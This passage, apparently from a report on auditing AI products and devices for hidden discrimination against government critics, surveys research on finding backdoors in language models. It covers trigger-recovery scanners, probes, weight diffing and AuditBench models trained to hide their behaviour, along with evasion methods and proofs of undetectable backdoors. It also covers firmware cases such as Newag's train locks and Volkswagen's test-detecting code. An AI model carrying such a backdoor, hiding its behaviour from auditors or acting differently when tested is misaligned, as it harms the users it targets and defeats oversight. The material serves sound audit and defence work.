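Results for political censorship were much weaker than for the planted backdoors. None of the relevant groups of prompts appeared in the top ten for the Chinese model DeepSeek-7B. The study only tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the method works on larger ones.

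A maker who knows about the method can try to evade it by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. The researchers tried this with the Harry Potter model. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers instead of all of them. They conclude that it is difficult to evade the method and keep the behaviour. This conclusion is less reassuring for a product that gives critics worse service, because its maker may want a fault that occurs only some of the time.

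### Reconstructing the trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a four-step scanner they built to try to recover the trigger itself. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. Without a message to respond to, the model often produces text resembling its training data, including complete poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, then looks for fragments of text that recur in the output.

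Third, it places each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L(x) = average over prompts of [γA(x) + δH(x) + ζP(x)]

A is the amount of attention (information flow inside the model) from the prompt's words back to the fragment. It is often low in backdoored models, because they process the trigger almost separately from the request. H mainly measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, which tends to fall when a backdoor activates. P measures how likely the model's usual answer still is after the fragment is added. The Greek letters are the weights given to each part. The lower L is, the more the fragment looks like a trigger.

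Fourth, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments really changes the model's behaviour.

It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain phrase. In one of those five, the fragment it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a fragment is enough for an auditor, who needs to show that a hidden condition exists and can work out its exact form later.

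The second step would be difficult for a political condition, because people criticise a government in countless ways and the poisoned examples might have no fragment in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that an adversary could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. An auditor could still read the leaked text and notice that unusually many examples begin with political complaints. This would require the model to have memorised those examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models.

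The last step also needs a suitable measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared answers for similarity in one task and counted security flaws in the other. To find the trigger in the dinner example, an auditor would have to check for nuts, which means already suspecting the payload, though not necessarily the trigger.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers auditors who know what behaviour worries them but not what causes it. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models and tried several ways of recovering the triggers. The simplest was to add each of some 24,000 random words or word fragments to about 150 prompts and see which one most often produced the bad behaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and the search took about 3.6 million responses per model without testing any combinations.

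They also tried three methods that start with arbitrary text and improve it step by step, using the model's weights to calculate which changes help. These never recovered a trigger, but found text that broke the model's safeguards whether or not it was related to the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. For triggers defined by meaning rather than exact words, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports success on toy backdoors but failure in more realistic settings.

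### Probes and comparisons between versions

A probe can sometimes detect that a backdoor is active even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments on sleeper agents in which probes detected imminent bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger.

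The probe responds only when the input contains the trigger, so an auditor still has to find an input that contains it. The company running the product could do this more easily by applying the probe to real traffic, where its critics' messages would contain the trigger, so it would not have to list every combination. But the result comes from models built for testing, and the same signal may not appear in another family of models or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe. Careless work on a dinner plan may also produce a weaker signal than the behaviour in those experiments.

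An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed, which is called model diffing. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared several methods on five backdoors planted in the same small model. Two were triggered by the subject of a request. One made the model bring up whales whenever the user asked about classical music, and the other made it take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him.

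The most successful method compared weights. The auditor subtracts the old version's weights from the suspect's, one table of numbers at a time, and splits each difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern that the changed weights respond to, uᵢ is what they add to the model's activations in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The auditor then translates the uᵢ with the largest σᵢ into lists of words. For the classical music backdoor, "whale" should appear near the top of a list. The best version of the method put a word naming the backdoor among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

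That score depends on knowing the right word, which a real auditor wouldn't. The auditor would have to read the lists and notice something strange. A payload like carelessness, which has no word of its own, would be even harder to notice. The method also needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model, and a company that built its model from scratch with the condition already in it may not have one. A normal update also changes many other things at once.

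Each kind of comparison also has a known weakness. Methods that compared activations or outputs on ordinary text could easily fail when the researchers trained the backdoored models to behave like the original on requests without the trigger. Comparing weights still worked in that case, but the researchers could defeat it by rearranging parts of the network without changing what it computed. No method withstood both tricks, so an auditor should use more than one.

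As a control, similar to the placebo in a paired test, the researchers trained a second model for each backdoored one, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the control models as in the backdoored ones. The method had found a phrase that the models learned to recognise, which doesn't show that the phrase changed their behaviour.

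### Giving the tools to an investigator

Most tests of these methods use backdoors that the methods' developers built or selected, so their success rates are hard to compare. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and is trained not to confess to it when asked.

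The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table gives average success rates for some of the tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
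| Having the suspect continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the suspect write the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Writing the beginning of the suspect's answer to many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box and used another model to write a wide variety of prompts. Without that model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessions. These tools gave little or no help on models that had learned from sample conversations.

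Differences between the tasks help explain why this appears to contradict Lamerton and Roger, whose static black-box techniques found nothing until the auditor knew the politician. Some behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, so a varied set of prompts will elicit them. But such a set will rarely trigger a condition that applies only to critics who keep bees. Lamerton and Roger also used only ten prompts per technique, each sampled three times.

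Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent then failed to use. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably investigate better. Auditors should measure whether the whole investigation succeeds, since a tool that works well on its own may add little to it.

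### Changing the model's estimate of the user

Thousands of combinations of signals may feed into one internal estimate of the user's political views. If an auditor can find and change that estimate, they can test whether it affects the service, without having to list the signals that could produce it.

The auditor would first collect natural conversations with critics and supporters of the government and look for a direction v in the model's activations that separates the two groups. The direction has to work on new conversations too, or it may reflect only the wording of the first ones. The auditor would then give the model a task with no political content, such as the dinner plan, and shift its activations while it works:

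h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the changed one and α sets the size of the shift. The prompt stays exactly the same, so wording, dialect and education can't differ between the two conditions. If Q is the quality of the plan, the effect is

E[Q | task, no shift] − E[Q | task, shift towards "critic"]

A positive result needs controls, because any large disturbance can make a model's work worse. The auditor should also try random shifts of the same size, a shift towards "supporter", and a placebo shift, such as towards "football fan". If only the shift towards "critic" causes nuts to appear in the plans, the model's estimate of the user's politics is a likely cause. The auditor can then remove that estimate from conversations with real critics and check whether their plans improve.

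Researchers have tried the main parts of this test separately. Holmov and colleagues made a model refuse fewer harmful requests by shifting its estimate of the user's intent. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues did something similar with a harmless backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German after a set phrase. Neither experiment measured whether a model does ordinary work worse when it classifies the user as a critic of the government.

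The second experiment shows why the auditor has to change the activations as well as read them. In one layer, the researchers found internal features that recognised the French and German triggers equally well, with a best F1 of 0.946 for each. When they activated features like these without the trigger, the model switched to French in up to 95% of cases but to German in at most 7%, possibly because German made up less than 1% of its training data. Many of the features they examined recognised a trigger reliably but had little influence on the output.

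Even a careful version of the test could miss a planted condition, because a backdoor might identify critics through a mechanism separate from the estimate that the auditor found. Antoun and colleagues cite earlier work on the same family of models in which the trigger's signal travelled through a part of the activations that ordinary language probes missed. A negative result would therefore show only that this estimate doesn't affect the tasks tested. If the estimate does affect them, that still wouldn't show that anybody planted the effect.

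### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools can't completely solve the search problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone can build backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

The first construction hides the backdoor from black-box tests by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The backdoored model misbehaves only if the input contains a valid signature, so an auditor without the key would have to break the signature scheme to see any difference from the clean model. The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The person training the model follows the prescribed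 method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers the method uses.

Both proofs rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. They concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than assistants that write long answers. The second proof covers only certain training methods based on random features. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that backdoors in today's assistants are undetectable.

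A condition aimed at political critics also differs from these constructions because critics don't attach secret signatures to their requests. To affect many of them, the condition has to respond to things that ordinary people say and do, and an auditor can do the same. The maker could get around this by having the app add a hidden signature to requests from selected accounts. The condition would then be very hard to find by testing the model alone, but the app or the server would have to contain the code that chooses the accounts.

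There is also a limit on what an attacker can hide by poisoning training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret rule enters the model only through the labels of training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. Call the rule V, so that V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set of labelled examples S. Anyone who has a similar set can run the same training and use the resulting model to predict which inputs are triggers:

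h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

B is 1 if the backdoor responds to x and 0 if it doesn't. If the trained model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

The auditor can reconstruct the rule about as accurately as the attacker planted it, using no more examples than the attacker did. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too complicated for the auditor to learn.

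Experiments with four language models were consistent with the proof. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the auditor's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, neither the attacker's models nor the auditor's did better than chance.

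Labelled examples are hard to get. Kaneko tested this by using an existing tool to find inputs likely to set off a backdoor whose trigger was up to ten pieces of text that all had to appear together. With one or two pieces, the auditor learned the rule as easily as if someone had supplied the correct labels. With three to eight pieces, it needed more examples, and with ten pieces, most attempts failed even when it had 10,000 examples. Combined conditions are therefore hard to find from inside the model as well as from outside. For a political condition, the examples might come from donated logs in which some users got visibly worse answers than others.

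The proof doesn't protect users from a maker who writes the rule into the weights instead of teaching it through labels. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network most language models use.

If detection is impossible, it may still be possible to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this can work in some cases without finding the backdoor first, and without access to the weights. They draw on a technique that replaces one question with several random ones. Suppose a model is meant to compute a function f for which

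f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To find f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. Each question looks random by itself, so a trigger hidden in x is very unlikely to reach the model. Repeating this with other values of r and taking the most common answer protects against occasional errors.

Their method for removing all backdoors at once assumes that the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one dominated by regular mathematical patterns. A week of dinners has no such structure. The nearest practical equivalent would be a separate program that passes on only what the task requires, such as the number of days, the budget and the nut allergy. That would keep Monday's complaint from the model whether or not it mattered, but it would also remove any personal details that might have improved the plan. The program wouldn't help if the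 maker's server had already marked the account.

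## Examining firmware, local software and network traffic

If a hidden condition is in ordinary code rather than a model's weights, an auditor who obtains the code may be able to read the condition directly. In two well-documented cases, one involving trains and the other cars, outsiders extracted the software from machines that behaved suspiciously and found rules unknown to the public. Neither case involved politics, but the methods would also work on a smart speaker or a household robot.

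### Trains that would not start

In spring 2022, the Polish repair company SPS finished overhauling the first of eleven Impuls trains for Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. The trains' manufacturer, Newag, had bid about $750,000 more for the work. After SPS reassembled the train, the train's computer reported that it was ready to run, but no power reached the motors. The same happened with the next train. SPS's penalties for late delivery reached 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023).

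According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), someone at SPS then searched the internet for Polish hackers, and the company hired three members of a group called Dragon Sector. Their tools could load new software onto the train's control computer but couldn't copy what was already there. Eventually the hackers found a debugging interface, a connection that engineers use to look for faults, and copied the memory through it byte by byte.

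They then compared copies of the software from working and locked trains. This was slow because almost every train had a different version, but they found stored values that were set in one train and zero in another. They could test these values at a desk because a computer removed from a train ran long enough to show whether it would power the motors. They used corrected settings to start a train less than an hour before the railway's representatives arrived at the workshop.

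The hackers took months more to work out why the trains had locked. The code contained the GPS coordinates of several workshops, including one run by a rival manufacturer, and disabled a train that spent at least ten days at one of them. Newag's own workshop was also on the list, but with an extra condition, presumably for testing. Other code locked a train when somebody replaced a certain component, which it detected from the serial number. One train was programmed to fail after a million kilometres. The hackers examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24.

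The lock's rules also changed over time. According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, the original lock seems to have counted only the days a train stood idle. Two trains that were waiting to go to SPS locked up before they got there. Newag got them running but didn't say how, and the hackers later found that the trains' software now waited 21 days and also checked the location. These two trains are valuable evidence because Newag had blamed the earlier failures on SPS's workmanship, and SPS had not worked on either train.

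The best confirmation came from a badly written rule. One train was programmed to report a broken compressor if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. An independent workshop was due to service that train in November 2021, so the programmer probably meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards". But the code checked the day and month separately, so the rule applied only from the 21st to the end of November and December. The train happened to be out of service on the planned date, and it failed a year later.

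The hackers had unlocked the other trains by changing stored settings. This one needed a change to the program itself, which would have required a new safety certification, so they did not modify it. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) reports that this train locks itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and recovers on the first of the following month. The code can therefore be used to predict when an unmodified train will fail, which is very strong evidence that the hackers understood it correctly.

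### Newag's denial and the court cases

In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), Newag says that it has never installed anything designed to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It argues that it has no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It also says that SPS never asked for a software licence and that unauthorised tampering could have caused the anomalies. Railway Technology quotes Newag's president suggesting that competitors had interfered with the software.

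SPS hired Dragon Sector because the trains wouldn't start, so the hackers can't have caused the original failures. As Woźniak points out, Newag also states in its lawsuit that the hackers installed no modified software. Somebody else could in theory have added the locks earlier, but would have needed access to several operators' trains. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the hackers' conclusions trustworthy. The hackers could tell from the code what the locks do, but not who ordered them.

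Newag has sued SPS and the three hackers in two courts. iFixit reports that Newag is seeking 6,453,000 zloty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5,100,000 zloty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, and the judge rejected Newag's request to hold the trial in private. Neither case appears to have a publicly reported judgment. Part of the dispute is whether the hackers had the right to decompile the software, meaning to convert it back into code a programmer can read.

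The authorities have been slow to act. Newag says the competition office declined to open a case in 2022 because it saw the complaint as a civil matter. But *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that antitrust authorities and prosecutors had since taken up the case, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau has been examining a contract for 17 Newag trains since March 2024, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

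### Cars that recognised a test

The Volkswagen case began with emissions measurements rather than an examination of code. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while the driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University instead put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on the rollers. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment was unlikely to be at fault.

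Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and offered a software update. In September 2015, after regulators found that the updated cars still polluted too much, it admitted using a defeat device, which is code that detects an emissions test and lowers emissions only during the test.

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how the code recognised a test. They had no source code, so they analysed firmware, some of it from car enthusiasts' forums. The software kept track of d(t), the distance the car had driven t seconds after the engine started, and compared it with several stored profiles of official tests. The car matched profile i as long as

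Lᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ Uᵢ(t)

where L and U are the lower and upper limits for that test. On a normal journey, the distance soon fell outside the limits of every profile, and the car switched to a mode that polluted more. Later versions also checked the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers. A Fiat model had a cruder rule that reduced its emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time most official tests are over.

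Because the researchers knew what the code looked like, they could search for it automatically. They found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 firmware files, covering eight years of production. A match shows that a file contains the mechanism, but someone still has to measure how much more any particular car polluted.

Volkswagen's documentation called its emissions-cheating mechanism an "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. An auditor therefore can't rely on programmers' names for things. A smart speaker could have a function with a similarly innocent name that recognises auditors by their new accounts or repetitive requests.

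### Applying the procedure to a smart speaker

Suppose a paired test has shown that the speaker from the dinner example answers critics of the government more slowly. The auditor could then look for the cause as follows:

1. Buy several identical speakers from different shops. Some go to critics and some to supporters, one stays in its box, and a few are for experiments that may destroy them. (Dragon Sector disabled one spare train computer and burned out another.)
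2. Extract the firmware from an update file, through a debugging interface or from the memory chip. Copy the stored settings separately, and copy them again after each stage of the test.
3. Compare the copies between critics and supporters, between older and newer versions, and on the same speaker before and after Monday's complaint.
4. Search for branches, the points where the program chooses between two actions, that depend on who the user is, where the speaker is or what somebody said.
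5. Trigger each suspicious branch on a bench, changing one value at a time.
6. Use the findings to predict how an unopened speaker will behave, and then test the prediction.

The comparison should be easier than it was with the trains, because makers of consumer devices usually install the same version on very many of them. The auditor can calculate a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes. If the hashes from a critic's speaker and a supporter's match, both run identical code, and any difference within the device must come from stored data. Different hashes don't prove wrongdoing, because companies often release an update to some customers first.

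For the fourth step, the auditor can work from both ends. Starting from an input such as the account number, they follow it through the program to see which decisions it affects. Starting from an action that could make the service worse, such as a timer or a choice of server, they work backwards to see what controls it. Suppose the two searches meet at this line, which is invented:

if account.segment == 7: wait(6000)

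If a product's code delays answers by six seconds for accounts in segment 7, that segment could be critics of the government, customers on a cheaper plan or people testing a new feature. The list that defines it may exist only on the company's server. When Dragon Sector found GPS coordinates in train firmware, it could look them up on a map, but a segment number has no such obvious meaning.

If answers slow down in a bench test when the auditor changes a supporter's segment to 7, and speed up when the auditor changes it back, the segment causes the delay. To find out what the segment means, the auditor has to see which accounts receive it. If new accounts with otherwise identical histories get a 7 after political complaints but not after complaints about a referee, the segment very probably depends on politics.

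The auditor needs the unopened speaker because taking a device apart can change how it works. Newag makes this argument about the trains. An auditor whose speakers have all been modified will struggle to rebut the argument, even if it is wrong.

### What a device can reveal

How much an auditor can learn from the device depends on where the condition is.

| Item | What the auditor can read | What may stay hidden |
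|---|---|---|
| Rules in the firmware | The exact condition and its effect | The reason for it |
| Keyword lists | The words, if the maker stored them as text | The words, if the maker stored only their hashes |
| Configuration | The values set for this user | What the values mean |
| Logs | Past commands, errors and delays | Anything the device didn't record or has deleted |
| Calls to a model | The address, and often the model requested | Which model actually answers |
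| A model stored on the device | Its weights | A condition it has learned |
| Decisions on the server | Only their effects | The condition itself |
| Code sent while the device runs | The code, if the auditor captures it in time | Earlier and later versions |

Storing only the hashes of words doesn't hide a keyword list very well. An auditor can hash the names of every party, politician and newspaper in the country and look for matches, unless the maker has mixed a secret key into the hashes.

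Many voice assistants do little on the device beyond listening for their name and sending the recording to a server, so finding nothing wrong in their firmware rules out very little. A household robot's software is worth examining more closely because the robot has to do more locally. It can't wait for a server before it stops for a child on the stairs, for example. But if the robot contains a speech recogniser with a backdoor that responds to one person's voice, reading the surrounding code won't reveal it, and the auditor would need the methods for examining weights.

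Some devices encrypt their firmware and accept only software from the maker. An auditor may then have to read the program from working memory while the device runs, or exploit a security flaw. If neither works, the auditor can still watch what the device does and what it sends.

### Robots with undisclosed connections

In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, contained an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right key could have used it to take complete control of a connected robot. Later that year, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about its sensors and internal services to two outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator.

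A case involving a robot vacuum cleaner comes closer to being an example of worse service. In 2025, the engineer Harishankar Narayanan described blocking the address to which his iLife A11 vacuum sent its logs. The vacuum later stopped working. The service centre found nothing wrong and sent it back, but it soon failed again at home. Narayanan took it apart and reported finding a remote-access tool in its software and a log of a remote command at the time of the failure. The vacuum worked again after he reversed the change the command had made.

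Outsiders can also gain remote control of devices. In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums, including their cameras, while trying to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. DJI's server had not properly checked which devices a user was allowed to access.

None of these examinations tested whether a robot treats people differently because of their politics. Evidence that a robot sends data to a server doesn't show that the maker uses the data to judge the owner, and a remote-access tool may exist only for repairs. Narayanan's account concerns a single device, and the log didn't show whether a person or an automatic rule had sent the command, or why. The cases do show that a maker may be able to change one customer's robot remotely without the customer knowing. Firmware that an auditor copies one day may therefore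 be a poor guide to how the same robot behaves a few days later.

### What encrypted traffic still shows

An auditor can record everything a smart speaker sends and receives by connecting it to the internet through a computer they control. Encryption normally hides the content of the messages, but not the address they go to or their size, direction and timing. The name of the server is often visible too.

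In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise whether an encrypted chatbot conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic, using only the sizes and timing of the messages. The classifiers worked very well for many of the 28 models tested. Several companies have since added random padding to hide the length of each piece of text, which also makes auditing harder.

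In a paired test, the auditor plays the same recorded request to a critic's speaker and a supporter's speaker, then compares the traffic. If only the critic's speaker contacts an extra destination, that suggests it is reporting something or using a different service. If the critic's speaker consistently uploads more data for the same recording, it is adding information, perhaps from memory. A shorter download suggests a shorter answer. These differences also occur by chance, so the test needs many repetitions and a null test.

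Timing can locate a delay. The total wait is

T = T(before sending) + T(waiting for the server) + T(before speaking)

The timing of network traffic can help locate the cause of the critic's nine-second wait for a dinner plan. If the request left the speaker at once and the reply began to arrive eight seconds later, the delay was on the server or in the network. If the reply arrived within a second and the speaker then stayed silent for eight, the firmware is the part to examine.

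*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) compared Amazon Echo speakers with different user profiles. The researchers gave the profiles different interests by using different kinds of voice apps, and kept a control with no particular interests. They recorded the network traffic and the advertising that each profile received. Advertisers bid up to 30 times as much to reach some of these profiles, which shows that what people do with a speaker can affect how other systems treat them. The study didn't measure whether any profile got worse answers, but the same setup could be used to do so.

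To read the content as well, an auditor can try to make the speaker trust a computer that decrypts the traffic and passes it on. This fails on many devices because they accept only the maker's own security certificate. The auditor then has to modify the firmware or read the message in memory before the speaker encrypts it. Even a full copy of the messages shows only what the server received and returned. If the server looks up the account and finds that it belongs to a critic, that lookup never crosses the owner's network.

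### Proving which code is running

An audit of one smart speaker is useful to other customers only if their speakers run the same software. Makers sign their firmware with a secret key, and the device checks the signature before it installs an update. This protects users from forged updates, but a maker can sign a special version for critics just as easily as the normal one.

A public update log makes it harder for a maker to secretly send critics a different version of its software. The maker adds the hash of every release to a list that nobody can alter without detection, and devices refuse any software that isn't on the list. A version for critics would have to be listed too, and an auditor could ask what it was for. If the maker also publishes the source code and a reproducible way of building it, outsiders can check that the code they read produces the software on the list.

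Remote attestation lets somebody check the software on a machine they can't open. The auditor sends a random number r, and a secure chip in the machine returns

Sign(k, H(software), r)

H(software) is the hash of what the machine loaded, k is a secret key inside the chip, and r prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. Apple combines these methods in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. It publishes the software in a log, and a customer's device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches a log entry.

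Attestation could expose a company that gives auditors one version and customers another, but it wouldn't show that the version is fair. According to Railway Technology, Dragon Sector insisted that all the Polish trains still ran the original, unmodified software. Volkswagen's cars also ran genuine Volkswagen software. In both cases, attestation would have confirmed that the machines were running what their makers intended.

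An attestation for an AI model can include a hash of the weights, which proves that the model is the one an auditor examined. But if the auditor missed a backdoor in those weights, the hash will still match. The model's behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the memory stored about the user and the data attached to the account. If the attestation doesn't cover these, two users can have valid proof that they are using the same model while one of them gets worse service.

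### A paired test for a robot

A robot can give worse service in ways that don't appear in text, such as dropping things more often, taking longer to start moving, or stopping too far away for someone to reach the glass it has brought. An auditor can measure these differences in a furnished test room, using the same four identities as the proposed home assistant test.

Each participant should perform every identity's script, each in a separate run, so that the auditor can separate the effect of what someone says from that of their voice, face and height. Each run needs a cleared memory or a new account. After the scripted remark, every participant makes the same request, such as "Please bring me the glass of water from the kitchen," from the same mark on the floor.

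| Measure | How to record it | What else could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Whether the full glass arrives within three minutes | A slippery glass or an obstacle |
| Delay | Time from the last word to the first movement | A slow network or a low battery |
| Repeated requests | How often the speaker has to ask again | Accent, volume or background noise |
| Distance kept | The gap between robot and person when it stops, from a ceiling camera | The speaker's height, posture or movement |

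The robot should start each run from the same place with a similar battery charge, and the auditor should randomize the order of the identities. People who score the videos should watch them without sound, so that they don't know which script they are judging. The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as worse service. A robot that stops 20 centimetres further away may just be more cautious, but if a person in a wheelchair can't reach the glass, the robot has failed the task.

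Delays and distances vary continuously, so the auditor needs a different formula for the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ, when individual measurements have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

An auditor needs about 141 runs per group to detect a half-second difference in delay if delays have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Matching runs by speaker and room reduces this to about 56 pairs if the delays within pairs have a correlation of 0.6. At five minutes a run, testing 56 pairs takes roughly nine hours for one comparison, not counting the time to reset the room.

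A second version of the test can show whether the robot is responding to speech or appearance. One person stands silently on the mark while a loudspeaker beside them plays the different scripts, so the cameras record the same person every time. If the robot still takes longer to bring water after the critical scripts, it isn't reacting to the person's appearance. If the difference disappears, appearance may matter, but the robot may also have detected that the voice didn't come from the person in front of it. The auditor should therefore also compare the two versions using the script with no complaint, to measure how much the loudspeaker itself changes the robot's behaviour.

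## From a measured gap to its cause, and the right to look

Suppose an audit has confirmed that an assistant puts nuts into 10% of the dinner plans for critics of the government and 2% of those for its supporters. To find out which part of the product causes the gap, the auditor can repeat the test while changing one part at a time. This may involve creating fake accounts, copying software or breaking terms of service, so the auditor also needs to know what the law allows.

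### Changing one layer at a time

The easiest product to investigate is one whose maker publishes the model's weights, sells access to the same model through an API and also uses it in an app. The auditor can run the same test in four settings:

1. The published weights run on the auditor's own computer, with Monday's complaint placed before Tuesday's request.
2. The API receives exactly the same text.
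3. The app runs with memory off, and the complaint and the request come in one conversation.
4. The app runs with memory on, and the request comes in a new conversation the day after the complaint.

| Own computer | API | App, memory off | App, memory on | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | The model's weights |
| No gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | The company's server, which may add hidden instructions, a filter or a router, or run a different version of the model |
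| No gap | No gap | Gap | Gap | The app's system prompt, filters or router, or the data attached to the account |
| No gap | No gap | No gap | Gap | Memory |
| Gap | No gap | No gap | No gap | The weights, though something in the product prevents the effect |

CrowdStrike used only the first setting, so its results may not apply to DeepSeek's app.

Here is an invented set of results, with 375 plans for each group in each setting.

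| Setting | Supporters' plans with nuts | Critics' plans with nuts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.3 points |
| API | 2.1% | 1.9% | −0.3 points |
| App, memory off | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3 points |
| App, memory on | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8.0 points |

An equivalence test with a margin of 3 points rules out a meaningful gap in the first three settings. A clear gap in one setting and none in another doesn't prove that the settings differ, so the auditor should compare the gaps directly. Turning memory on increases the gap by 7.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12.

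Memory could have this effect in two ways. The app may paste a saved note, such as "User is angry with the government", into the model's input, and the model may then work less carefully. Or the server may use the note to send the request to a weaker model. To tell which is happening, the auditor can copy the note into the version on their own computer. If the plans get worse there too, the model is reacting to the note, perhaps because the note is blunter than the original complaint. If they don't, the auditor should look at how the app uses its memory. Replacing the note with one about a football referee can help check whether the political content matters. The app may also hold information that it doesn't show the user, which the auditor can't copy.

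Comparing releases can narrow the search further. The model is the likely cause if the gap begins when the company changes the weights, but the cause is probably elsewhere if the weights stay the same. Because companies withdraw old versions, an auditor should save weights, firmware and answers before suspecting anything.

An auditor can't run a private copy of a closed model, so they can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the server's filters and hidden instructions. Even with open weights, the private copy needs the same settings as the company's version, such as how randomly it picks words. Otherwise a difference between the two may have nothing to do with politics.

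### Rival explanations

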